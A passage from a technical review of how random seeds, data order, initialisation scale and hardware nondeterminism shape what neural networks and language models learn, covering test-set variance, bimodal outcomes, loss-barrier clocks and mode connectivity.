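Some differences between seeds disappear when examined more closely. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He did 60,000 runs with different seeds at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Someone who tried enough seeds could find a network that scored above 95%.

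To test whether a network with a high test score was really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. A better network should do well on both. But the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other only when training was short, as in runs of four epochs.

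The explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the runs should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. When this holds for all n test images, and ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

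(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-epoch runs, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess measures how much the networks differ in quality. Subtracting the variances gives 0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.034², so the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of fresh images would have a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. Jordan's more exact calculation gives 0.033 points for the 64-epoch runs and 0.52 points for the four-epoch runs.

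Jordan also proves that some variation on a finite test set is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated, a property that other researchers had found to hold approximately in practice. Take a task with two classes, and consider all the images that a share q of the runs put in class 1. Calibration means that a share q of these images really do belong to class 1. A random run is wrong about those with probability 1 − q and about the rest with probability q, so its average error rate is

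q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is q(1 − q) in both cases, which is half the error rate. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is therefore the error rate divided by 2n. With 10% error and 10,000 test images, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points between seeds, even if no seed were better than any other. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it fitted the measurements almost perfectly.

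Calling this variation sampling noise can be misleading, because the networks do differ in accuracy on those 10,000 images. They classify some images differently, so any finite set will favor some networks over others. On a larger set, these differences cancel out. Jordan's result therefore shows that the runs are equally good, but not that they compute the same function. Knowing that all seeds have the same average accuracy is little help in predicting how a network will classify a particular image.

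The cancellation is much weaker when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.071 on a newer set meant to resemble it. It was 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. The variance was also far higher on the other two test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images than on the ordinary ones, and Jordan did not know why such sets produced more variance.

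The BERT results suggest one possible reason. If the 100 models had made independent errors on the subject-object swaps, the standard deviation between runs would have been at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences, and the best and worst runs would have been about 25 points apart. The actual gap was 66 points, so the errors must have been strongly correlated, as one would expect if a model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all of these sentences wrong. On ordinary data the shortcut and the correct rule usually agree, so how much a model relies on the shortcut barely affects its score, but a shifted test set can consist entirely of cases in which they disagree.

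Unstable training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, most of the variation between seeds was again noise, and underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, that standard deviation was 2.08 points, and test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. It is therefore worthwhile to run the larger model several times and keep the best result, but doing this with the smaller model mostly picks out a lucky run.

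### Repeated pretraining of language models

McCoy's models all started from the same pretrained BERT, so their differences arose during fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining itself, training language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each size has ten runs, one of which came from an earlier project. Here the seed also determines how documents are packed into training sequences.

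Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the tests that any of them could do. The individual answers were less consistent. To measure agreement between runs, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed until the end of training. If a question has four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same one 62.5% of the time. Meanwhile, each run's answers grew closer to its own final answers, so the runs were settling on partly different answers.

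In two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size (410 million parameters), the loss spiked during training, and final accuracy on at least one test was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size. Van der Wal and colleagues found no other outliers by this criterion. They also trained simple classifiers to predict grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activations, and the results were similar across seeds.

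Multiple-choice answers reveal only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q in a given context is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

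summed over all possible next tokens s. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Averaged over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, the divergence went through four phases:

1. **Uniform phase, up to about step 16.** All the models still assign nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
2. **Sharp convergence, steps 16 to 256.** The models learn how common each token is and largely ignore context. Since token frequencies are almost the same for every seed, the models become more alike.
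3. **Sharp divergence, steps 256 to 2,000.** The models begin to use context, and each does so differently.
4. **Slow reconvergence, from step 2,000 on.** The larger models gradually become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time that models form induction heads, components that help them continue patterns from earlier in the text.

In the third phase, the models grow apart even though every model's predictions are improving throughout. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 1%, because that is how common the word is. If one later gives it 20% and the other 40%, both predictions are much better but they no longer agree.

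Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models converged most reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the", and less reliably on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than before it began. This pattern makes sense if models trained with different seeds converge where the data provide plenty of evidence and diverge where evidence is scarce, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

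Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, changing the seed alters a model less than changing its size, fine-tuning it or storing its parameters at 8-bit precision. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. Between Pythia models of different sizes, it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7. In a broader collection of models, fine-tuning typically changed a model by 0.40 bits per byte, and 8-bit storage changed it by 0.44. Kishino and colleagues left out seeds 3 and 4 because of their loss spikes, so the figure for seeds describes ordinary runs rather than the full range of outcomes.

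Both divergence studies used text from the Pile, which the models had trained on. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that perfectly fitted the distribution of their training text would all assign the same probabilities to text. Better training should therefore bring seeds closer together on such text. It need not do so on inputs that the training text leaves undetermined, which is where the BERT models disagreed. Fehlauer and colleagues did find broadly the same four phases on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. That is some evidence beyond ordinary text, but ordinary text also teaches this preference very thoroughly.

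### Two-peaked outcomes

Averages over seeds can hide distinct groups of runs. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, with few models in between. This is a clear example of the distinct clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger had listed as a separate property of path dependence.

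The clusters also affect whether an ability looks emergent, meaning that it seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train one model of each size and plot the scores. Suppose that 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones land in the high cluster. The average score then rises steadily with size. But a researcher with one run per size might get small and medium models from the low cluster and a large model from the high cluster, and report a sudden jump at the largest size. Another might get models from the high cluster at every size and see only gradual improvement. Zhao and colleagues could easily produce either kind of curve by choosing among seeds.

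When scores fall into two separate clusters, a standard deviation describes the risk from a new seed poorly. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the mean is 50%, a score that no run gets. Two runs that agree are also weak evidence that a third will, because two runs land in the same cluster half the time if the clusters are equally likely.

### Whether scale removes the variation

Larger models reconverge faster, so seeds might stop mattering once models are large enough. There is little evidence on this because large pretraining runs are expensive to repeat, and most of it concerns benchmark scores.

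Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by up to 8 and 9 points on two tests of extracting information from documents. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, were relatively stable. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was also relatively stable, so models that predicted text about equally well could differ noticeably on particular tasks. Allen-Zhu's main comparisons of architectures don't cover the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training, partly because it depends so much on the seed and the training order.

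*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) compared three seeds of a standard pretraining run with 3 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens. The average scores over ten benchmarks were close, at 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The overall BLiMP score varied by 1.6 points, and single categories varied more. For words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context, the three scores were 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. The variation in an average over many tests is therefore a poor guide to how much any one behaviour varies.

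The LAMBADA results don't support a firm conclusion about whether variation shrinks with scale. The 3-billion-parameter runs were only 1.3 points apart, compared with up to 4 for the smaller model, but eight runs usually span a wider range than three. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 1.7 times as wide. Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged each run over its last six evaluated checkpoints, which smooths out some fluctuation, and the two sets of models had different architectures and training data.

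On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points between seeds. Part of the variation in these benchmark scores may therefore be noise of the kind Jordan found on CIFAR-10. Separating that noise from real differences between seeds would require checking whether seeds that do well on half the questions also do well on the other half.

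In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. The more these runs' scores differed on a benchmark, the more a single run's score tended to fluctuate on it near the end of training (R² = 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). Since training many large models is too expensive, they recommend estimating variation between seeds from the fluctuation between the last checkpoints of one run.

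This substitute is reasonable for deciding whether a small benchmark gain is real, but it would be unsafe as a test for path dependence. A run that had settled into the low cluster on long addition could score very consistently from one checkpoint to the next, even if a run with another seed would have ended up in the high cluster. The correlation is also across benchmarks, so it helps identify noisy benchmarks but not the behaviours that a different seed would change.

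The largest models in this group have 7 billion parameters. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores vary between models of this size that differ only in their seed. They wanted to use this variation to compare training data, since a new data set should count as better only if it raises the score by more than a change of seed would. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the study included ten such runs, each on 210 billion tokens, and the checkpoints are not public. Other researchers therefore cannot test these models for shortcuts or other behaviours that the original benchmarks missed.

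| Study | Parameters | Runs | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 million to 410 million | 10 at each of five sizes | Initialisation and data order |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | Initialisation in ten, data order in ten |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 8 | Initialisation and data order |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 3 | Initialisation and data order |
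| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Random seed |

Even the 7-billion-parameter runs are small by current standards. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pretraining now often uses tens of trillions of tokens, at least about fifty times as many as each of these runs used. Their budget allowed only one run for most configurations. So few runs can also easily miss uncommon outcomes. If one seed in twenty produced an unusual model, a set of ten runs would include no such model about 60% of the time, and a set of three would include none about 86% of the time.

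There is some evidence that larger models agree more closely across seeds on ordinary text, but it comes from models with at most 410 million parameters. In larger models, average benchmark scores are fairly stable, but scores on individual tasks are less so. None of these large sets of runs repeats McCoy's comparison, which uses a separate test to check whether models with the same score on an ordinary test have learned different rules. It is still unknown whether scale removes that kind of variation.

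### What the frequencies leave unexplained

For some behaviours, repeated runs refute claim (a), that all runs reach essentially the same model. BERT's use of word overlap and the ability to add long numbers both depend on the seed. A weaker form of the claim holds for familiar images, on which the networks have almost the same average accuracy but disagree about particular images.

The same experiments cannot show whether static properties of the solutions determine the odds, as claim (b) says, or whether the odds can be found only by following training, as claim (c) says. Suppose 30% of seeds produce a model that can add long numbers. This could be because such models occupy a smaller share of parameter space than models that fail, which would fit (b), or because they arise only when a certain component happens to form early in training, which would fit (c). Running another thousand seeds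 would give a more precise estimate of the 30% without favouring either explanation. McCoy's suggestion that many minima are equally attractive has the same problem, since the 100 scores show that runs end in different places but not what made each place likely.

Repeating all the runs under a second training recipe is more informative. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the least variation. Doubling it to 1.0 increased the estimated variance in underlying accuracy about fivefold, although the architecture, data and initialisation were the same. If networks trained at both rates fit the training data equally well, no single posterior P(f|S) can account for this change. But the comparison changes the size of every training step, so it cannot show whether the outcome depends on the initial weights or the data order. Changing the whole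 seed cannot show this either, because it usually changes both at once.

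## Experiments that change initialisation, data order or hardware separately

A single seed usually controls several sources of randomness. A researcher can separate them by giving each source its own seed and training many times, changing only one of the seeds.

Initialisation and data order are the obvious sources of randomness in training. Many recipes also distort the training images at random (data augmentation) or switch off random units at each step (dropout). The hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. A graphics processor splits a long sum among parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Because the processor rounds after every addition, a different order can change the last digits of the total. Software can force a fixed order, but training then runs more slowly.

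Published "seed variance" may include fewer sources of randomness than readers assume. In the training code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, the seed controlled the initialisation and dropout but not the shuffling, so all three runs of each model saw the data in the same order.

### A grid of initialisations and data orders

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, varied initialisation and data order separately when fine-tuning a large version of BERT. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained parameters, so only the 2,048 parameters in a new final layer, out of 340 million in total, were initialised randomly. The researchers trained the model with every combination of 25 initialisations of this layer and 25 data orders on each of three small language tasks. They also ran a 15-by-15 grid on a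 larger task, for a total of 2,100 runs across the four tasks.

On a paraphrase task, scores across the whole grid had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. With either source fixed and only the other varying, the standard deviation was still 5.8 or 5.9 points on average. To see what this implies, split the total variance into three parts:

V_total = V_init + V_order + V_pair

V_init measures how much initialisations differ after averaging over data orders, and V_order measures how much data orders differ after averaging over initialisations. V_pair measures the variation that depends on the particular combination of the two. Fixing the initialisation removes only V_init, and fixing the order removes only V_order. In the published figures, V_init and V_order are each no more than about a tenth of the total, which leaves more than four fifths for V_pair. An initialisation that does well with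 one data order may therefore do badly with another. But each combination was run only once, so V_pair also includes any randomness that neither seed controlled.

Much of the spread on the small tasks came from runs that failed, scoring about as well as always guessing the most common label. Some initialisations also seemed good across tasks. One ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. If the rankings were random, the chance of any initialisation doing so well would be below one in a thousand, although Dodge and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results. Their significance tests are less convincing because they compare the best of 25 seeds with the worst, and these would differ by luck alone.

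### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, applied the same design to image classifiers and included hardware as a source of variation. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10. The hardware runs used the ordinary, faster mode of cuDNN, a library of operations for graphics processors. In one test, this mode changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

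| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying all four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points. If the sources had contributed independently and their effects had added up, it would have been √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or about 0.47 points.

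The runs in the last row suggest why. Summers and Dinneen fixed every source of variation, then moved one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Training amplified the difference. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, though both runs finished at about 90%. Any source that alters the weights starts this amplification, so each produces nearly the full spread by itself and a second source adds little. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the variation comes from initialisation.

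In linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, starting training with a one-bit difference did not change any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back. Even then, a one-bit difference can cause less disagreement between runs than varying every source of randomness. On MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, two runs that started one bit apart disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied.

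The instability continues past the start of training. Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for some epochs before letting them vary. Runs that separated after 50 of the 500 epochs ended nearly as far apart as runs that differed from the beginning, and the spread shrank only gradually as runs separated later.

The rows of the table may look so similar partly because the variation between runs has a ceiling. Once one source of randomness has made the runs' errors independent, adding a second cannot make them more so. With 10% error and 10,000 test images, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 points for equally good runs with independent errors, though the comparison is rough because the formula is for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The table shows that each source can change which images a network gets wrong among those similar to its training data, but not that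 each source can change which rule the network learns.

The results are also consistent with the fixed-distribution assumption, even though changing a single bit of the initial weights can change the model a run produces. Runs that start from almost the same weights vary as widely, and their predictions differ as often, as runs that start from unrelated weights, so by these measures the initialisation hardly affects the distribution of models.

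### Separating the sources in pretraining

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models with 300 million parameters, trained with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. If the two contributions were independent, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105.

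Each condition had only five models, and a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these figures cannot rank the two sources or even rule out that their effects add up. Kim and colleagues got a more informative result by combining the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different errors. Varying either source alone gave most of the benefit of varying both, with data order helping slightly more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise reports no detectable increase in similarity between models from two pretraining runs that shared only an initialisation or only a data order.

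In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found a difference between the effects of changing initialisation and data order. They studied PolyPythia variants with 160 million parameters, three labelled as changing only the initialisation and three as changing only the data order. They estimated how far each example in samples of the training text moved the model towards its final parameters. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. This pattern was highly consistent across the initialisation variants and somewhat less so across the data-order variants.

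That is weak evidence that data order matters more. The measure tracks which texts move the parameters and does not directly measure how the finished models behave. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also compared the models' earliest checkpoints and found that the released initialisation variants have the same initialisation and data order as the original Pythia model. Nishida and colleagues may therefore have found consistency because these runs did not differ in initialisation or data order.

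The mislabelled models are still useful as an accidental experiment. They were near-copies of the original pretraining run, but by the end of training their parameters were about as far from the original model's as those of the variants trained on the data in a different order. This is consistent with the effect of the one-bit changes.

### Data order and the rule a network learns

To find out whether a single source of variation can change the rule a network learns, researchers need test inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. They took networks pretrained with CLIP, a method that uses images and their captions, fine-tuned them on one kind of object, such as squiggles, and tested them on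 others, such as photographs of real things.

In the two combinations of network and training data that generalised best, the runs split into two groups. Four of five vision transformers trained on squiggles scored nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, while the fifth did much worse. Three of five convolutional networks trained on handwritten characters scored above 80%, and the other two did much worse. Each network's runs started from the same pretrained weights, and Tartaglini and colleagues state that the only randomness was in how the training examples were batched. They conclude that the order of examples determines whether a network learns the general solution.

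The evidence shows only that changing the order was enough to change what the network learned. A one-bit change to a weight might have split the runs in the same way. To show that some orders favour the general solution, researchers would have to repeat a successful order with small perturbations and check whether the network still learned that solution. The claim that only batching varied is also true only if the classifier added to each network always started from the same values and the hardware was deterministic.

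LeDoux tested the effect of data order more directly by changing how the order was chosen. His networks were trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With the usual reshuffling in every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. It reached 99.5% within 659 epochs under two policies that repeated the same order in every epoch, one using a deliberately structured order and the other a single random shuffle. An order designed to work against learning prevented it entirely.

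In the networks that generalised, the main frequency of the internal representation matched the structure of the data order and was the same for every seed tested. Runs can therefore agree across seeds even when the outcome depends heavily on data order. If the networks trained on reshuffled data also fitted their training examples, no single posterior P(f|S) could describe all these ordering policies. However, the task is unusual because a repeated order can match the mathematical structure of the answer.

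### Memory of the initial scale

Instead of asking whether two runs differ, Das and colleagues asked how much a deliberate change to the initialisation still matters after training. They multiplied the random initial weights by an overall scale σ and defined initialisation memory as

Mem = max A(σ) − min A(σ)

where A(σ) is the average test accuracy over all seeds at scale σ, and the maximum and minimum are over the scales tested. The accuracy is that of the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Memory is therefore a property of the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

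The main experiment trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, or 6,250 runs in total. All the optimisers started with a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD. With batches of 128 images, plain SGD had a memory of 26.5 points, even though networks at every scale fitted the training images almost perfectly. Adam, AdamW and Muon, which transform the gradient before each step, had memories of 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain the difference between it and SGD.

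Weight sizes show the same contrast. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, whereas the other three optimisers brought the weights of all the networks towards a common size. With smaller batches of 16 images, memory fell to 1.6 points for Adam and 22.8 for SGD.

SGD's memory of the scale was 0.0 points at a batch size of 128 under the well-tuned recipe, which combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. Average accuracy rose to 94.2%. This test compared only the smallest and largest scales, so it could have missed a difference at scales in between.

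The effect of initialisation scale is a problem for arguments from the prior over functions. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer, so multiplying the initial weights by a constant should barely change what the untrained network computes. Scaling the weights up mainly makes each training step smaller relative to them. Networks at different scales therefore start from nearly the same prior over functions, but still reach very different accuracy under plain SGD.

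### Clocks for forgetting

Training for longer did little to reduce SGD's memory, so the number of epochs cannot be what governs forgetting. Das and colleagues propose three other measures, or clocks, which they motivate with a network of two parameters, a and b, that outputs abx. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. The gradient is then gb for a and ga for b, and one step of gradient descent gives

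a_new = a − ηgb  and  b_new = b − ηga

Squaring and subtracting gives

a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

The imbalance a² − b² is a trace of the initialisation. Gradient flow preserves it forever, but finite steps reduce it by a fraction proportional to η². Part of that reduction comes from random differences between batches, which are smaller when the batches are larger. With η_k for the learning rate at step k and m for the batch size, the clock for SGD is

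T_SGD = (1/m) Σ η_k²

A penalty on large weights, with strength λ, shrinks the imbalance directly. Its clock is

T_L2 = λ Σ η_k

In the two-parameter network, the penalty alone multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exp(−2 T_L2). Adam scales the gradients of a and b separately, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel in the update to the imbalance. The clock for Adam and similar methods is therefore Σ η_k rather than Σ η_k².

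The clocks explain why extra epochs made so little difference. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, T_SGD is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. For Adam, the corresponding clock reaches about 94 in 300 epochs. These figures ignore the learning rate decay in the 300-epoch runs.

The penalty on large weights allows a closer check. The table gives results for SGD without momentum at a batch size of 128, with T_L2 calculated in the same way. All rows except the last come from a single seed.

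| Learning rate | Penalty strength λ | T_L2 | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

Two quite different recipes with a T_L2 of 0.94 have nearly the same memory, but other recipes with equal T_L2 match less closely. At a batch size of 16 and a T_L2 of 7.5, 2.8 points of memory remained with the lower learning rate and 0.4 with the higher one, perhaps because the higher rate also advances the SGD clock. Das and colleagues describe the clocks as a way to organise their results, since they have proofs only for linear networks. All their experiments used small images, and they name language models as an important next test.

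Path dependence is therefore a property of the training recipe, and developers can increase or reduce it. Training with a low learning rate, large batches and no weight decay preserves the influence of the initial scale, while larger steps, weight decay or an Adam-like optimiser remove it.

Weight decay can also make out-of-distribution behaviour more uniform. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using every combination of five initialisations and three data orders for each configuration. The training data fitted both the rule that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the rule that its brackets are properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings.

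On strings where the rules gave different answers, all the one-layer networks with weight decay followed the counting rule. Without weight decay, some one-layer networks judged a string by its first symbol instead. Weight decay also made deeper networks more consistent, but it pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. A developer could therefore use weight decay to make runs agree without knowing in advance which rule they would follow.

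### Forgetting the scale and forgetting the seed

The outcome of a training recipe can depend on the seed even if it doesn't depend on the initial scale. Das and colleagues average accuracy over ten seeds before comparing scales, and each seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. Averaging removes the differences between seeds, so the measured memory of the initial scale can be zero even if the ten seeds produce ten different functions.

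Summers and Dinneen's networks show that this can happen. Their recipe closely resembled the tuned one that removed the effect of scale. It used data augmentation, the same momentum and weight decay, and an even higher learning rate. Yet two networks whose initial weights differed by a single bit disagreed on about a tenth of the test images. In the two-feature example, weight decay shrinks the weights but preserves the ratio between them, which suggests one way both findings could hold.

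Raising the learning rate can have opposite effects on the two kinds of dependence. Das and colleagues reduced the influence of the initial scale by raising it, whereas doubling it in Jordan's experiments made the variance in underlying accuracy between seeds about five times larger.

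## Paths of low loss between separately trained networks

Researchers can test how two separately trained networks are related by averaging their parameters in varying proportions and measuring the loss of the resulting networks. If the loss stays low at every proportion, the two may be versions of a single solution.

### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two trained networks with the same architecture. For any α between 0 and 1, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ gives a network on the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding average of the two networks' own losses:

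B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is almost no barrier between them. A "mode" is a well-trained solution, and a basin is a region of parameter space whose low-loss solutions are linearly connected.

The height of a loss barrier can be a poor measure of how differently two networks behave, as the two-feature model shows. The model fits its single training example whenever a² + b² = 1. Two runs that ended with (a², b²) at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give very different outputs on the input (1, 0), but the model halfway between them outputs 0.9 instead of 1 on the training example, so the barrier is only 0.005. Flipping the sign of a in the first run leaves the function unchanged, because the output depends only on a² and b². Halfway between the original and flipped versions, however, a is zero and the output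 is 0.2, so the barrier is 0.32, which is 64 times as high as the barrier between the two runs.

Both pairs can also be joined without any rise in loss by following the circle a² + b² = 1 instead of a straight line. Along the circle from the first run to the second, the output on (1, 0) falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the training loss stays at zero.

### Curved paths

Large networks have such detours too. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different initialisations. On the straight line between two networks, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90% for one architecture, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and to 80% and 66% for two others. They then searched for a way round:

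1. Place a bend in the path, starting at the midpoint of the straight line. The two trained networks stay fixed as the ends.
2. Pick a random position on the path and compute the parameters there.
3. Take a gradient step that moves the bend so as to lower the training loss at that position.
4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

A path with a single bend was enough to connect two networks while keeping training loss and test error nearly constant along it. When Garipov and colleagues repeated one search with a new seed, they found a different path, whose bend was 29.6 units from the first one. For comparison, the two networks were 50 units apart.

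Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a different method. They placed a series of intermediate networks between two trained ones, lowered the loss of each, and added more wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. Training and test loss stayed essentially flat along the finished path, but test error rose slightly. They conjecture that all parameter settings with loss below a certain low value form one connected region.

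The networks along such a path do not all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along, which reduces error only if the two make different mistakes. When the second network was 40% of the way along the path, the pair did as well as the average of the two independently trained networks.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the result to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures with captions. They tested one pair of runs for each model. The method of Draxler and colleagues failed on NanoCLIP, where the training loss along the path reached 6.69. Yao and colleagues kept the loss at or below 0.09 by moving a few layers at a time towards the second network and retraining after every small move.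 For the diffusion model, networks in the middle of the path generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends, although their training loss was about the same.

Yao and colleagues also report, citing another 2026 paper, that the code Garipov's group released contains an error and that its procedure does not always yield a valid low-loss path. The finding for image classifiers does not depend on that code, because Draxler and colleagues used their own method.

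Curved paths do not show when the outcome of a run is settled. Researchers construct them after training, with a search that starts from both finished networks, and ordinary training never follows them. Curved paths also do not show that two networks are alike. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) shows that, given enough parameters, some continuous low-loss path exists between any two solutions, even if they rely on entirely different features of the input. Straight paths are much rarer, so they could be more informative.

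### Matching hidden units

A barrier can arise merely because two networks have the same hidden units in different orders. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 512 units therefore has more than 10^1,000 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separate runs end up with the same one. Averaging the seventh units of two networks may blend units that detect unrelated features.

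In 2021 Entezari and colleagues proposed that any two networks trained by SGD become linearly connected once the right reordering lines up their units. *Git Re-Basin*, a 2022 paper by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, supplied the matching algorithms that most later studies use. One of them compares activations, the outputs of the hidden units:

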